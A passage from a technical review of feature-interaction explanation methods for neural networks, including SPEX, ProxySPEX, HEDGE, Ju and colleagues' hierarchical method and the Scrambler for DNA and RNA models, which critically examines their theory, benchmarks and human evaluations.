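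Among the most extreme scores, Archipelago's phrase scores had a correlation of 0.836 with human ratings of how positive the phrases were, compared with 0.286 for Shapley-Taylor and −0.018 for the Shapley interaction index. But a human rating of a phrase such as "bad, awful" describes the phrase's total effect, so the test favours methods that measure total effects.

Archipelago also ranked interacting pairs perfectly on four artificial functions of 40 features, while the two Shapley indices did little better than chance on three of them. The paper chose those functions to suit the two settings that Archipelago checks. All three contain a group of 20 features that matter only when all 20 are present, which almost never happens in a random sample. The exact Shapley interaction index for pairs in that group is small but not zero, so the failure probably comes from the sampling, not the index.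 *H-Sets* (2026), a recent method that uses second derivatives to find interacting regions in images, still uses Archipelago as a baseline.

### PredDiff: realistic replacements

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff's 2022 extension of PredDiff measures the interaction between two features by hiding each one separately, then both together. It compares the effect of hiding both with the sum of the separate effects. Apart from a choice of sign, this is the pairwise formula evaluated only with all other features visible.

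PredDiff uses different replacement values. It averages the network's output over values that fit the visible features, which is the conditional sampling described earlier. It therefore needs only outputs from the network, but it also needs a good model of the data, and the dispute over whether such scores reflect the network or the data applies to it too.

### Counting the runs

With d features, there are d(d − 1)/2 pairs and 2^d sets. Twenty features have 190 pairs, a manageable number, but calculating the exact Shapley interaction index of even one pair uses all 1,048,576 rows of the table. With 100 features, there are 4,950 pairs and about 79 million sets of up to five features, and the full table is far too large for any computer to calculate.

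Sampling rows helps because each output contributes to the estimates for many pairs at once. However, the errors grow with the number of features in the interaction. For one common sampling method, Thies and colleagues prove that the variance grows no faster than log d for single features, d for pairs and d² for groups of three, where d is the total number of features. If the total doubles, we would need four times as many runs to keep the bound for groups of three the same.

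Another way to save runs is to average over fewer settings. HEDGE, a method for text classifiers by Hanjie Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), does this by using only neighbouring words.

### The query channel

Karakaya and Ercetin, who treat masking as communication over a noisy channel, ask how many runs any method would need. In their main model, the output for a mask z is

Y = z₁φ₁ + … + z_d φ_d + random noise

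where only k of the scores φ are not zero. Finding out which k takes log₂ C(d, k) bits if every set of k is equally likely. The channel's capacity is the most information that one run can supply, on average, under any way of drawing the masks.

Their main theorem, a strong converse, shows that when the task needs more bits per run than the capacity, the chance of naming the wrong set approaches 1 as the runs and the number of possible answers grow together. This holds for any fitting procedure and any amount of computing power. They also show that below capacity, a search through every possible set almost always succeeds.

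The same formula gives an idea of how much more information it takes to identify interactions, though Karakaya and Ercetin do not apply it to pairs. Choosing 5 important features out of 50 takes about 21 bits. Fifty features form 1,225 pairs, and choosing 5 of those takes about 44 bits. This is only about twice as much information, although there are almost 25 times as many pairs as features.

The number of runs needed to obtain a given number of bits depends on the noise. In the linear model, a run supplies at most ½ log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance) bits. If the signal's variance is 15 times the noise's, the limit is 2 bits per run, so 21 bits require at least 11 runs. If the two variances are equal, the limit is half a bit per run, so 21 bits require at least 42 runs.

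The experiments are all simulations, so they don't show how many runs a real network needs. In one, 2 of 12 features mattered, which gives 66 possible pairs, and identifying the right one takes about 6 bits of information. An exhaustive search began to succeed at about the predicted number of runs. A sparse linear fit like LIME's needed more runs, and an ordinary linear fit like KernelSHAP's needed even more. Another experiment used a photograph of an astronaut, 300 masks, and a model that added the brightness of the face to random noise. The explanation was accurate when the image had far fewer than 150 super-pixels, but deteriorated rapidly as the number approached 300.

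The theorem also assumes that the noise in each run is independent of the noise in other runs. Most classifiers always give the same output for the same masked input. Without noise, the information limit in the linear model becomes infinite, so the theorem rules nothing out. For these classifiers, the "noise" can only represent interactions.

Karakaya and Ercetin test this case by adding pairwise terms to a noise-free simulation. Once these terms were about as large as the linear part, the linear fits kept selecting the wrong features. They describe this as interference. But the fits had no pairwise terms and used fewer masks than features, so the result shows the limits of a linear fit, not that interactions are impossible to recover.

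The proof also has a gap. One step drops a nonnegative term and treats what remains as an upper bound, which is valid only if the dropped term is zero. The term is zero when the masks don't depend on the answer, as in LIME and KernelSHAP, but the paper's formal model allows masks that do. The theorem should therefore hold for ordinary explanation methods, though not as generally as the paper claims.

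### Why sparse interactions are cheaper

Finding a few strong interactions may be feasible even when scoring all of them is not. For example, 1,000 features have 499,500 pairs, but specifying which five are strong takes only about 88 bits of information. This helps only if most interactions are close to zero.

There is some evidence that interactions are sparse. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reconstructed language models' outputs on masked inputs from the strongest 3% or 5% of interactions, with very little error. The list of interactions can still be long, since 10 features have 1,024 subsets and 3% of those is about 31. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models including Qwen3-8B and BERT-large, using 20 prompts for each combination of model and dataset. It also gives conditions under which interactions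 should be sparse. These include that the prediction gets stronger on average as more of the input is unmasked, and that the output does not fall too sharply as more is masked.

### SPEX

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses sparsity to explain inputs of about 1,000 features. It represents the network's output with a Fourier transform for masks, which is a sum of terms, one for each set of features. Each term's coefficient is added if an even number of the features in its set are visible, and subtracted if the number is odd.

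For "not bad", the coefficients are 0.45 for the empty set, −0.15 for "not", 0 for "bad" and 0.20 for the pair. With both words visible, the output is 0.45 + 0.15 + 0 + 0.20 = 0.80. The pair's coefficient is a quarter of the interaction and equals the size of the error that LIME's linear fit left in every row.

SPEX looks for the large coefficients without listing them all:

1. Choose masks in a pattern that sorts the coefficients into 256 groups and reveals only the total of each group. Do this with three different patterns.
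2. Repeat each pattern with selected features switched between visible and masked. If a group contains only one large coefficient, the changes in sign identify its features. An error-correcting code, of the kind used to send messages over noisy lines, protects this step against small errors.
3. Subtract the coefficients found so far, which may leave other groups with only one large coefficient, and repeat.

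*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of model runs needed at about 20,000 for 100 features and interactions among up to five of them. The number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so 1,000 features take only 50% more runs than 100.

An earlier method, the Sparse Möbius Transform, searched for Harsanyi dividends directly. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) cites it as an efficient option, but Kang and colleagues say it fails in practice because small errors in the outputs grow into large errors in the dividends. Fourier coefficients don't amplify errors this way, and SPEX can then convert them into the other indices.

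Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering datasets. They measured how well each explanation predicted the model's output on 10,000 new random masks. On long inputs, SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that score single features. On short inputs, where it was possible to compute other interaction indices, it was about as accurate as the best of them and much faster.

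The most persuasive result comes from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles. People marked the sentences needed for each answer. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction that SPEX found consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. Across the dataset, SPEX's top interactions matched the marked sentences better than those of Faith-Shap and a related index.

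However, random masks rarely show all the features of a large interaction together. If each feature has an even chance of being visible, three particular sentences appear together in one mask in eight, but 20 particular words appear together in only about one in a million. SPEX would almost certainly miss an interaction that needs all 20 words. The accuracy test also uses random masks, so it would not reveal the omission. Sparsity also depends on the interaction index. An output that requires 20 features at once has a single nonzero Harsanyi dividend but more than a million tiny Fourier coefficients.

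### ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP

Butler and colleagues reduce the number of runs by using another pattern. When a large group of features interacts strongly, smaller groups within it usually do too. They examined the strongest interactions in 20 examples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. On average, more than 80% of the groups formed by removing one feature from a strong interaction were also among the strongest. Since they found these interactions with SPEX, the figure describes the interactions SPEX can recover, which may not be all of those in the network.

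ProxySPEX runs the network on randomly masked inputs and trains a set of decision trees to predict the outputs. Trees are good at finding nested interactions because they add one feature at a time. ProxySPEX then extracts the Fourier coefficients from the trees. Keeping about 200 of them gave almost the same accuracy as keeping them all.

On the sentiment and captioning tasks, ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. Across four datasets, it predicted masked outputs about 15% to 25% better than a sparse linear model. The tests still used 2 to 8 times d·log₂ d masks, where d is the number of input features, or 9,216 to 36,864 runs for a 512-word text. With that many runs, SPEX clearly beat the linear model only on sentiment. ProxySPEX's trees also do poorly when interactions are sparse but not nested, as in a function that depends on three features together but not on any one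 or two of them.

ProxySHAP, the method of Thies and colleagues, also trains decision trees on the outputs, but it calculates the Shapley interaction index directly from the trees and does so much faster. It can then estimate the trees' error and correct for it. Across 54 datasets, it generally had the lowest error, often by a factor of ten or more.

The correction doesn't always help, because estimating it adds errors. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly when there are fewer than 30 features, or when the number of runs is much larger than d for pairs or d² for groups of three. On CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the correction made the calculation about ten times slower without improving the explanation.

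Some of the tests favoured ProxySHAP because many of the models for tabular data were themselves decision trees. But it kept its advantage on language, image and other models that were not decision trees. The true interactions for CLIP are unknown, so Thies and colleagues had to use insertion and deletion tests, whose results depend on how the test removes features.

### Can people read the results?

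A list of 200 coefficients may predict a network's outputs well and still explain little to a person. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to read than single-feature scores, and Kang and colleagues say that reviewing them by hand can be slow. Both groups call for better ways to display interactions.

One difficulty with interaction scores is interpreting their signs. Kang and colleagues explain a model's description of a photograph as "A dog playing with a basketball". The dog and the ball have a positive interaction because together they contribute more than they do separately. Different parts of the dog have negative interactions because they provide overlapping evidence. These negative scores do not mean that the parts are evidence against a dog.

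Kang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, and it answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a four-way interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever" that pushed the model away from the right answer. They suggest that the model had learned the original puzzle too well. That is plausible, but the interaction shows only that these words had a joint effect, not why.

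There is little direct evidence on how well readers understand interactions. In the user study in *EUCA* (2021), only a few participants correctly interpreted a coloured chart of how two features jointly affected a prediction. The survey *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) also found interactions between several features hard to visualise and understand, and called for more advanced user studies. Even for single-feature scores, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports mixed evidence that explanations help people. Some studies found that explanations made people rely more on a system whether or not it was right, while others found that explanations reduced this overreliance.

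Participants in the *EUCA* study wanted to choose which pairs of features to examine, or have the system suggest the important ones. A short list of suggested pairs would be easier to read than 200 coefficients, but its contents would depend on the interaction index. For the network that needs any two of three features, the list would include all three pairs under Shapley-Taylor and none under Faith-Shap.

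## What does Chen et al. (2020) change, and what does it leave?

A long list of interactions is hard to read partly because it doesn't show how words build up into phrases. HEDGE (Hierarchical Explanation via Divisive Generation) arranges a text as a tree, with the whole text at the top, phrases in between and single words at the bottom. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Hanjie Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) introduced the method, which is designed for text classifiers and needs only their outputs.

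### How HEDGE cuts a text

HEDGE works on spans, which are runs of consecutive words:

1. Start with the whole text as one span.
2. For every place where a cut could divide a span in two, measure the interaction between the two parts.
3. Cut where the interaction is weakest.
4. Give each of the two new spans an importance score.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until only single words are left, which takes n − 1 cuts for n words.

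The interaction in step 2, written φ, is the Shapley interaction index from the previous section with spans as the features. The set T contains only neighbours of the two parts, and d counts only the two parts and their neighbours. The output v is the probability of the class the network predicted for the full text. With two neighbours there are four possible sets T, so one candidate cut needs at most 16 outputs. Before the first cut there are no neighbours, so φ is the pairwise formula.

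For step 4, HEDGE runs the network on the span alone, with padding in place of every other word. The importance score is

ψ(span) = output for the predicted class − highest output for any other class

For a classifier with two classes, this score is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the predicted class. A score of 1 means that, given the span alone, the network would assign the predicted class a probability of 1, and a score of 0 means that it would assign each class a probability of 0.5.

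Take the review "not bad film", and suppose that "film" never affects the output, so the other numbers are the same as in the two-word table. The predicted class is "positive". A cut after "not" separates parts with an interaction of 0.80, the same as between "not" and "bad" before. A cut after "bad" separates parts with an interaction of 0.80 − 0.80 − 0.50 + 0.50 = 0. HEDGE therefore cuts off "film" first and keeps "not bad" together, with a score of 0.60. The next cut gives "not" a score of −0.20 and "bad" a score of −0.80. A reader can see from these scores that "not" and "bad" each point towards "negative" but together point towards "positive", which a list of single-word scores could not show.

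### "A waste of good performance"

The paper's example is "a waste of good performance", a review that a network classified as negative. LIME picked out "waste", and contextual decomposition, the method used in *Beyond Word Importance*, picked out "waste of". Neither selection explains why "good" did not make the classification positive.

HEDGE gave its highest score to "waste of good". This phrase appears at an intermediate level of the tree for an LSTM, and the levels below it show that "waste" turns "of good" from positive to negative. So the explanation accounts for "good" as well as the words that agree with the prediction.

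The same interactions could be used to build a tree from the bottom up, by repeatedly joining the two neighbouring spans that interact most strongly. Hanjie Chen and colleagues tried this and found that it worked less well. In their example, it joined "waste" and "good" only at the last step. They suggest this is because the bottom of the tree has the most features, which makes the estimated interactions less accurate, and early mistakes carry over into every later step.

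HEDGE's trees can also help explain a model's mistakes. An LSTM classified a positive review as negative, while BERT classified it correctly. The tree for BERT isolated "not a bad" at the first step. The tree for the LSTM showed no such phrase, only a strongly negative "bad". This suggests that the LSTM failed to combine "bad" with the negation, which would be useful to know when trying to improve it.

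### Weakest in sign, not in size

"Weakest" could mean closest to zero or furthest below zero. The paper's formula takes the minimum of φ, not of its absolute value, so a strongly negative interaction counts as weaker than no interaction. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) also describes HEDGE as choosing the smallest index. The instructions published with the code, UVa-NLP's *HEDGE*, don't specify whether the program follows the formula in this respect.

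The difference matters most for redundant words. In the earlier example of "bad" and "awful", the probability of the predicted class, "negative", is 0.50 with neither word, 0.90 with either word alone and 0.95 with both, so the interaction is 0.95 − 0.90 − 0.90 + 0.50 = −0.35. In the review "bad awful film", HEDGE would separate "bad" from "awful" before it removed the irrelevant word "film", whereas a rule based on absolute values would remove "film" first.

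Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules*, object that HEDGE ignores interactions in which words reduce each other's scores. HEDGE's choice is partly defensible, since "bad" and "awful" can each support the prediction alone and a reader may want to see them separately. The scores can also reveal the redundancy, because each word scores 0.80 and the pair would score only 0.90. But the pair may never appear in the tree, in which case the reader sees two high scores and can't tell that either word would have been enough.

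The sign causes a worse problem when a phrase opposes the prediction. Suppose a mostly enthusiastic review, which the network classifies as positive, contains "not good". In the earlier table, the interaction of these two words was −0.60 for the class "positive". Unless the neighbouring words change this value a lot, HEDGE will cut between "not" and "good" early. The tree then shows "good" with a score of 0.80, as though it supported the prediction, and may never show "not good" as a phrase. HEDGE is therefore better at finding phrases that support a prediction than phrases that oppose it.

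### What the deletion scores test

Hanjie Chen and colleagues tested HEDGE on an LSTM, a convolutional network and BERT, all standard at the time. Each network classified film reviews from two collections, the short sentences of SST and the much longer reviews of IMDB. BERT was the most accurate, at 92.4% on SST and 93.0% on IMDB.

The main test, a deletion test, measured the average fall in the predicted class's probability after removing the top 20% of words. SampleShapley, one of the comparison methods, estimates Shapley values from randomly chosen sets of words.

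| Method | LSTM, SST | CNN, SST | BERT, SST | LSTM, IMDB | CNN, IMDB | BERT, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.458 | 0.494 | 0.479 | 0.783 | 0.719 | 0.411 |
| SampleShapley | 0.450 | 0.487 | 0.462 | 0.757 | 0.707 | 0.355 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.441 | 0.434 | 0.464 | 0.630 | 0.598 | 0.335 |
| LIME | 0.444 | 0.473 | 0.134 | 0.764 | 0.691 | 0.060 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.360 | 0.387 | 0.411 | 0.542 | 0.464 | 0.223 |

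HEDGE scored best in every column, though often by little. It also scored best when Chen et al. replaced the top words with padding instead of deleting them. Leave-one-out did better than HEDGE when they removed only a few words.

These results provide no evidence about HEDGE's interactions. The test used only the single words at the bottom of the tree, and these are the same for a given text wherever HEDGE cuts it. A word's score comes from running the network on that word alone. For two classes, this gives the same ranking as adding each word to an empty review, which is the reverse of the leave-one-out test. The best-performing ranking therefore takes less account of other words than most of the rankings it outperformed. Hanjie Chen and colleagues fairly describe the test as a check on the importance score, but it can't show that the cuts are in the right places.

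Chen et al. (2020) also write that SampleShapley took 200 times as much computation as HEDGE. This seems to count only the one run per word needed for the importance score. Building the tree takes far more runs. A 20-word sentence has 190 candidate cuts in total, which require up to 3,040 model outputs with two neighbours, although many of these are repeats that a program can store instead of recomputing.

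### Tests of the phrases

The cohesion test does examine phrases. It takes the span with the highest score, removes its words from the text and puts them back one at a time in random places. It repeats this 100 times per text and averages the fall in the probability of the predicted class. If the network relies on the words as a phrase, scattering them should lower the probability.

The average fall for BERT was 0.124 on SST and 0.103 on IMDB. It was smaller for the LSTM (0.020 and 0.050) and the convolutional network (0.016 and 0.012). The only comparison method was ACD (agglomerative contextual decomposition), which builds a tree from the bottom up. On the LSTM, the average fall for ACD's spans was 0.015 on SST and 0.038 on IMDB.

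HEDGE's lead over ACD is therefore 0.005 on SST and 0.012 on IMDB. Part of that lead could come from span length, because both methods can select very long spans, and scattering twenty words disrupts a text more than scattering three. A comparison with random spans of the same length would have controlled for this, but the paper doesn't report one. Scattering words also changes their order, so the test measures sensitivity to order along with interaction. A network that ignored word order could combine "not" and "bad" correctly and still score zero.

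In the human evaluation, nine workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw IMDB film reviews with the top word or phrase from each method. They guessed the network's prediction from each explanation, or answered "N/A" if they couldn't tell. Their guesses matched the LSTM's predictions 89% of the time with HEDGE, 85% with LIME, 82% with leave-one-out, 68% with ACD and 56% with KernelSHAP.

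There were only 100 reviews, so the gap between HEDGE and LIME amounts to a small number of reviews. HEDGE could also show as many as five words where LIME showed one, and a longer quotation usually reveals more of a review's sentiment, whether or not the network used those words as a phrase. The comparison with ACD is fairer because ACD also shows phrases.

People who saw HEDGE's explanations correctly guessed 89% of the LSTM's predictions, 84% of the convolutional network's and 75% of BERT's, although BERT was the most accurate of the three models. Hanjie Chen and colleagues suggest a possible trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Another possibility is that HEDGE explains BERT less well, because BERT can combine words from anywhere in a review and five consecutive words may not include the words its prediction depended on.

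### Padding and distant words

HEDGE addresses joint effects, at least among nearby words, but does little about the other two weaknesses of masking.

HEDGE replaces every hidden word with the same padding token. Hanjie Chen and colleagues considered drawing replacement words at random from the dataset and averaging the outputs, but decided against it because it takes more computation. All of HEDGE's interactions and scores are therefore relative to one baseline, yet the importance score doesn't subtract the output for that baseline. If a network gives "negative" a probability of 0.70 when the input is all padding, then in a review it classifies as negative, a word with no effect scores 2 × 0.70 − 1 = 0.40. A mildly positive word that lowers the probability to 0.60 still scores 0.20, as though it supported the prediction. Omitting the subtraction shifts all the scores in the same direction,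 so it doesn't affect the ranking in a two-class deletion test, but it can mislead someone who reads the scores.

HEDGE's masked inputs are also among the least natural in this field. To score a single word in a 200-word review, HEDGE replaces the other 199 with padding. When it measures an interaction near the bottom of the tree, it leaves at most four words unmasked, because the formula hides everything beyond the neighbours. Unlike LIME, HEDGE gives no extra weight to lightly masked copies of the input.

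HEDGE's restriction to neighbours is a reasonable way to reduce computation, and many phrases consist of neighbouring words. But spans further away never count as context for an interaction, and a phrase can never skip a word. In "not, whatever the critics wrote, bad", the smallest span that contains both "not" and "bad" is the whole quotation. Once HEDGE has cut between two words, no lower level of the tree can bring them together again.

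### Groups that need not be neighbours

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection*, drop the requirement that the words in a group be adjacent. They point out that transformers such as BERT compare all the words in a text in parallel, so there is no particular reason for interactions to stay within a phrase. Some tasks require combining distant words. In one of their examples, the network has to judge whether a sentence about an available buffet implies another saying that a place "has a buffet". The important combination is "available" in the first sentence and "has a" in the second.

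Their method builds the tree from the bottom up. It starts with single words and repeatedly merges the two groups that interact most strongly, wherever they are. It can use any method that scores features. The interaction of groups g and h is

|score of g − score of g without h| + |score of h − score of h without g|

where "without h" means that the method hides or ignores group h when it scores g. With leave-one-out, both terms equal the size of the pairwise interaction while all other words are visible, so "not bad" gets 2 × 0.80 = 1.60. Because of the absolute values, the redundant pair "bad" and "awful" also gets a high value, 0.70, and the two words merge early.

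This doesn't catch all redundancy. If three words each suffice for a prediction, hiding any two of them changes nothing because the third is still visible, so every pair has an interaction of zero. HEDGE could detect such a pair because it also measures interactions while neighbouring words are hidden. But keeping the other words visible makes the inputs more natural, at least for the first merges.

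Ju and colleagues built one version on leave-one-out and one on LIME. They tested both on BERT, with SST-2 (the two-class version of SST) and MNLI, where the task is to judge how two sentences are related. These are the average falls in probability, in percentage points. The last column averages eight tests, which delete or pad 10% or 20% of the words in each dataset:

| Method | SST-2, 20% deleted | MNLI, 20% deleted | Average of eight tests |
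|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 42.0 | 68.2 | 52.5 |
| HEDGE | 44.1 | 70.9 | 54.7 |
| LIME | 55.8 | 78.9 | 62.5 |
| Ju and colleagues, with leave-one-out | 56.3 | 76.8 | 63.6 |
| Ju and colleagues, with LIME | 61.9 | 87.3 | 68.5 |

Merging words into groups improved leave-one-out by 11 points on average and LIME by 6. Unlike the test in the HEDGE paper, this test uses the groups to choose which words to remove. It starts with the highest-scoring groups and skips any group with more words than are left to remove.

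Plain LIME, which scores only single words, beat HEDGE by almost 8 points. In the HEDGE paper, LIME did so badly on BERT (0.134 on SST) that Hanjie Chen and colleagues thought it couldn't fully interpret such a deep network. Ju and colleagues got a result about four times as high from LIME with 2,000 masks per text. They used a different copy of BERT and reported the best of ten runs for LIME, but neither difference seems likely to explain such a large gap. LIME's poor result in the HEDGE paper probably came from how it was run, not from the method itself.

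The most useful test of HEDGE's restriction to adjacent groups comes from Ju and colleagues, who varied only the merging rule. They ran the leave-one-out version merging any groups, only adjacent groups, or groups chosen at random. Merging adjacent groups beat both random merging and the original word scores. Merging any groups beat merging only adjacent ones on both datasets at every level of removal. So phrases of neighbouring words capture something real about the network, but they miss some interactions it uses.

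Some of the results should be treated with more caution. LIME's scores at different levels of the tree come from separate fits and aren't comparable, so Ju and colleagues evaluated each of up to ten levels separately and reported the best. For a new text, nobody would know in advance which level that is. Ju and colleagues also acknowledge that the measure tends to favour methods based on erasing words, such as leave-one-out.

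They ran no human evaluation, because they thought a reliable one would have to be very large. This leaves open the important question of how well people understand groups of scattered words, which can't be drawn as an ordinary tree. Their diagrams show only the newly merged group at each level, so readers have to work out how the groups fit together. Phrases made of adjacent words may well be worth some loss of accuracy if people understand them much better.

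### Later hierarchical methods

Qian Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PE*, tested HEDGE and both of Ju and colleagues' versions again, on another copy of BERT. On Rotten Tomatoes, also a collection of short film reviews, deleting the top words lowered the probability by an average of 0.111 for HEDGE, 0.135 for the LIME version and 0.090 for the leave-one-out version, which had clearly beaten HEDGE in Ju and colleagues' tests. On TREC, a collection of questions to sort by type, the leave-one-out version did better than HEDGE when words were deleted and worse when they were replaced with padding.

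The size of the scores also changed. Deleting HEDGE's top 20% of words lowered the probability by 0.441 in Ju and colleagues' test on SST-2 but by 0.134 on Rotten Tomatoes. Because scores differ this much between studies, a lead of a few hundredths in one study is weak evidence that a method is better.

PE itself scored far higher than the others, at 0.328 on Rotten Tomatoes. It trains two additional sets of weights that map BERT's internal word vectors into a space where distances reflect meaning and grammar. It then joins words, adjacent or not, according to those distances and the effect of removing the words. PE is also fast, taking about 2 seconds to build a tree for a Yelp review, compared with 16 for the leave-one-out version of Ju and colleagues' method, 20 for the LIME version and 70 for HEDGE. But PE needs access to the network's internal vectors, and its trees don't come from measured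 interactions alone, since they also depend on distances in a space where two words can be close without the network combining them.

PE's lead is also hard to explain. PE scores each word using a leave-one-out score and two distances, and removing the leave-one-out score hurt its results most. PE therefore depends mainly on leave-one-out, yet it did more than three times as well as another method built on leave-one-out. This again suggests that implementation details matter a lot.

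*Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks* (2021) groups words that are far apart without building a tree. Its method, GMASK, learns to sort the words of two sentences into groups and masks whole groups at random to find which ones matter. A word's score depends on which groups it belongs to and how important those groups are.

For models that generate text, hierarchy is now mostly a way to handle long inputs. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) changes parts of a prompt and scores each part by how much the generated text changes. *AttriBoT* (2024) computes leave-one-out scores for whole paragraphs, discards the low-scoring ones, and then scores the sentences in the rest.

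That shortcut assumes that the effect of removing a paragraph is close to the sum of the effects of removing its sentences one at a time, so it treats the joint effects that HEDGE is designed to find as small. If two paragraphs state the same fact and the model needs it only once, removing either one alone changes nothing, so *AttriBoT* would give both low scores and could discard the only evidence for the answer.

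ProxySPEX, described in the previous section, comes closer to what HEDGE was meant to do. It finds interactions among words anywhere in a text, and a word can belong to several overlapping groups, which a tree doesn't allow. Butler and colleagues also used the interactions to predict which set of features would change the output most if removed together, then removed that set from the real input. This changed the output over 20% more than removing the features chosen by a linear model did. But ProxySPEX still replaces every hidden word with the same mask token, so its interactions depend on a single baseline, as HEDGE's do.

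## What does Linder et al. (2022) change, and what does it leave?

Cells make proteins by reading messenger RNA, usually starting at one particular AUG, a three-letter sequence called a start codon. If reading starts at an earlier AUG instead, the cell makes less of the protein. Suppose an RNA has two of these upstream AUGs, and either is enough to repress production. If a network has learned this rule and a researcher changes its input one letter at a time, disrupting either AUG will have no effect because the other is still there, so both will appear irrelevant.

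Linder, La Fleur and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks for Biological Sequences by Learning Stochastic Masks*, use this example to explain why they search for sets of features. The example has the same structure as the OR function in the earlier table, where leave-one-out scores missed redundant causes. Their method, the Scrambler, is for networks that take DNA, RNA or protein sequences as input.

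One upstream AUG is enough to preserve the prediction of low production, so an inclusion mask keeps only one. An occlusion mask has to hide both, because either would maintain the repression. If repression required both AUGs, as in an AND function, the inclusion mask would keep both and the occlusion mask would hide only one. We can extend this to all four functions of two features, if the inclusion mask must reproduce the output exactly and the occlusion mask must change it as much as possible:

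| Function | Features the inclusion mask keeps | Features the occlusion mask hides |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2 | 2 |
| AND | 2 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 2 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 |

Together the two masks tell the additive, AND and OR functions apart, which Shapley values can't do, but neither mask is enough alone.

### Hiding a letter by degrees

A network for DNA receives four numbers at each position, a 1 for the letter that is there and a 0 for each of the other three possible letters. Setting all four to zero, or blurring them with those at neighbouring positions, produces an input that doesn't correspond to any letter. The Scrambler instead replaces hidden letters with real letters drawn at random.

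A separate network reads the sequence x and outputs a score S for each position, which can be anything from zero to infinity. The new letter at that position comes from the probabilities

softmax(log b + S·x)

where b is the background distribution, which states how common each letter is at that position. The softmax function takes the exponential of each number and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. In effect, the formula multiplies the original letter's background frequency by e^S, leaves the other three alone and rescales all four.

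If the four letters are equally common, the original letter has a probability of e^S / (e^S + 3):

| Score S | Probability of the original letter | Probability of each other letter | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| ln 3, about 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 1.24 |
| Infinite | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these probabilities and the background. It is zero for a fully scrambled position and 2 bits for one that always keeps its letter. (An early version of the method, in Linder, La Fleur and colleagues' *Efficient inference of nonlinear feature attributions with Scrambling Neural Networks* (2020), coded absent letters as −1 instead of 0. This doubles the effect of S, so a score of ln 3 gives a probability of 0.75.)

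### Training the Scrambler

The network that produces the scores learns from thousands of sequences. For each one, the training procedure draws 32 scrambled copies by default and runs the network being explained on them. It then adjusts the Scrambler to minimise

average prediction error + λ·(t − average information per position)²

The prediction error measures how far the outputs for the scrambled copies are from the output for the original. The target t sets how much information the mask should let through, and λ sets how strictly each sequence must meet it. To train an occlusion mask, Linder and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the prediction error and divide x by S instead of multiplying, so a high score means the letter is scrambled more. The network being explained never changes.

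If all letters are equally common, a target of 0.25 bits is equivalent to keeping one letter in eight and scrambling the rest. The researcher therefore decides roughly how large the mask will be, and would have to try several targets to find the smallest sufficient size. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Linder and colleagues made this easier by training one Scrambler that takes the target as an input, so they could vary the mask size after training.

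Because the Scrambler trains on many sequences, it learns which features usually matter across the dataset. In *Interpreting Neural Networks for Biological Sequences by Learning Masks*, Linder, La Fleur and colleagues (2021) regard this as useful for discovering biological rules but possibly undesirable in other cases. An engineer looking for an unusual reason behind one mistaken prediction may do better to run a search on that input alone.

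### Polyadenylation

Before an RNA leaves the nucleus, the cell usually cuts its end and adds a tail of As, a process called polyadenylation. Many genes have several possible cutting sites, and the network APARENT uses the sequence around a site to predict how often the cell will cut there. Linder and colleagues trained an inclusion Scrambler on APARENT with a target of 0.25 bits. APARENT's predictions for the scrambled sequences closely matched its predictions for the originals (R² = 0.85), so a small part of each sequence explained most of the variation in its predictions.

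They then kept only the 5% of letters with the highest scores, about ten per sequence, and replaced the others with random letters. The Scrambler's median divergence from the original prediction was 0.32, lower than for any comparison method, and a deeper Scrambler reduced it to 0.28. But this test is very close to the Scrambler's training objective, while most of the comparison methods, such as integrated gradients, don't optimize for preserving predictions among random letters.

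Another test used the same letters with a different network, DeeReCT-APA, which was trained on mouse polyadenylation data. Across 1,737 sequences, the rank correlation between its predictions for the original and partly randomised sequences was 0.67 when the Scrambler chose the letters, 0.66 with integrated gradients and 0.65 with DeepLIFT, which compares activity inside the network with its activity on a reference input. The deeper Scrambler, which had done better on APARENT, also scored 0.65, so its additional accuracy seems to have come from details specific to APARENT. An explanation of APARENT can rightly include such details, but for learning about polyadenylation, the Scrambler improved little on the older methods in this test.

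The occlusion version also learned shortcuts. It could disrupt the predictions most by scrambling Ts scattered across the sequence, without hiding the short patterns where proteins are known to bind. Linder and colleagues added a filter that made the Scrambler select neighbouring letters, which avoided the scattered Ts but disrupted the predictions less. On handwritten digits, the occlusion Scrambler in the 2020 paper learned to turn a 3 into a 5 and a 5 into a 3. Because its training rewards any large change in the prediction, it may select features whose loss makes the input look like something else, even if other features provided more evidence for the original prediction.

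### Upstream reading frames

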